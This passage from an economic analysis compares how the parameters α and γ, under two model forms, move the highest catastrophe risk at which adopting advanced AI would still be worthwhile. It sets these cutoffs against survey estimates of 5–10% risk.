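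In percentage points, α matters most when γ is close to 1. In form B, raising α from 0 to 0.7 lowers the cutoff by 20 points at γ = 1 but by only 3 points at γ = 2, because the cutoff is already much lower there. The proportional effect is slightly larger at γ = 2, where the cutoff falls by two thirds, compared with a little over half at γ = 1.

α affects the decision only if it moves the cutoff past the actual risk. In the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites in his later work, the median estimate of that risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. At γ = 1, the cutoff stays above 10% in all three cases, so α would not change the decision. At γ = 2, form B puts the cutoff below 5% whatever α is, while form A puts it just above 5% in all three cases.

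The range of α makes the biggest practical difference at intermediate values of γ. At γ = 1.5, a common estimate from people's own choices about risk, the cutoff with α at 0 is 10.3%. In form B, it falls to 8.5% in the low case, 6.7% in the middle case and 3.6% in the high case. Someone who believed the risk was 5% would adopt the AI with α at 0 or in the low case, narrowly adopt it in the middle case, and reject it in the high case. In form A, the cutoffs are 10.4%, 10.3% and 8.7%, so that person would adopt the AI in all three cases. The two forms agree at γ = 1, so the choice between them matters only when utility is more curved than that.

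The estimates of α and γ also aren't independent, because a high α can make wellbeing data look as if γ were 1. Under form B with γ = 2 and α = 0.9, data on ordinary incomes would look that way, but the cutoff would be 0.5% instead of the 36% that a reader would calculate from γ = 1 and α = 0. Such a high α goes against most of the evidence. Still, a high estimate of α should also make people less confident that γ is 1, and both changes lower the acceptable risk.
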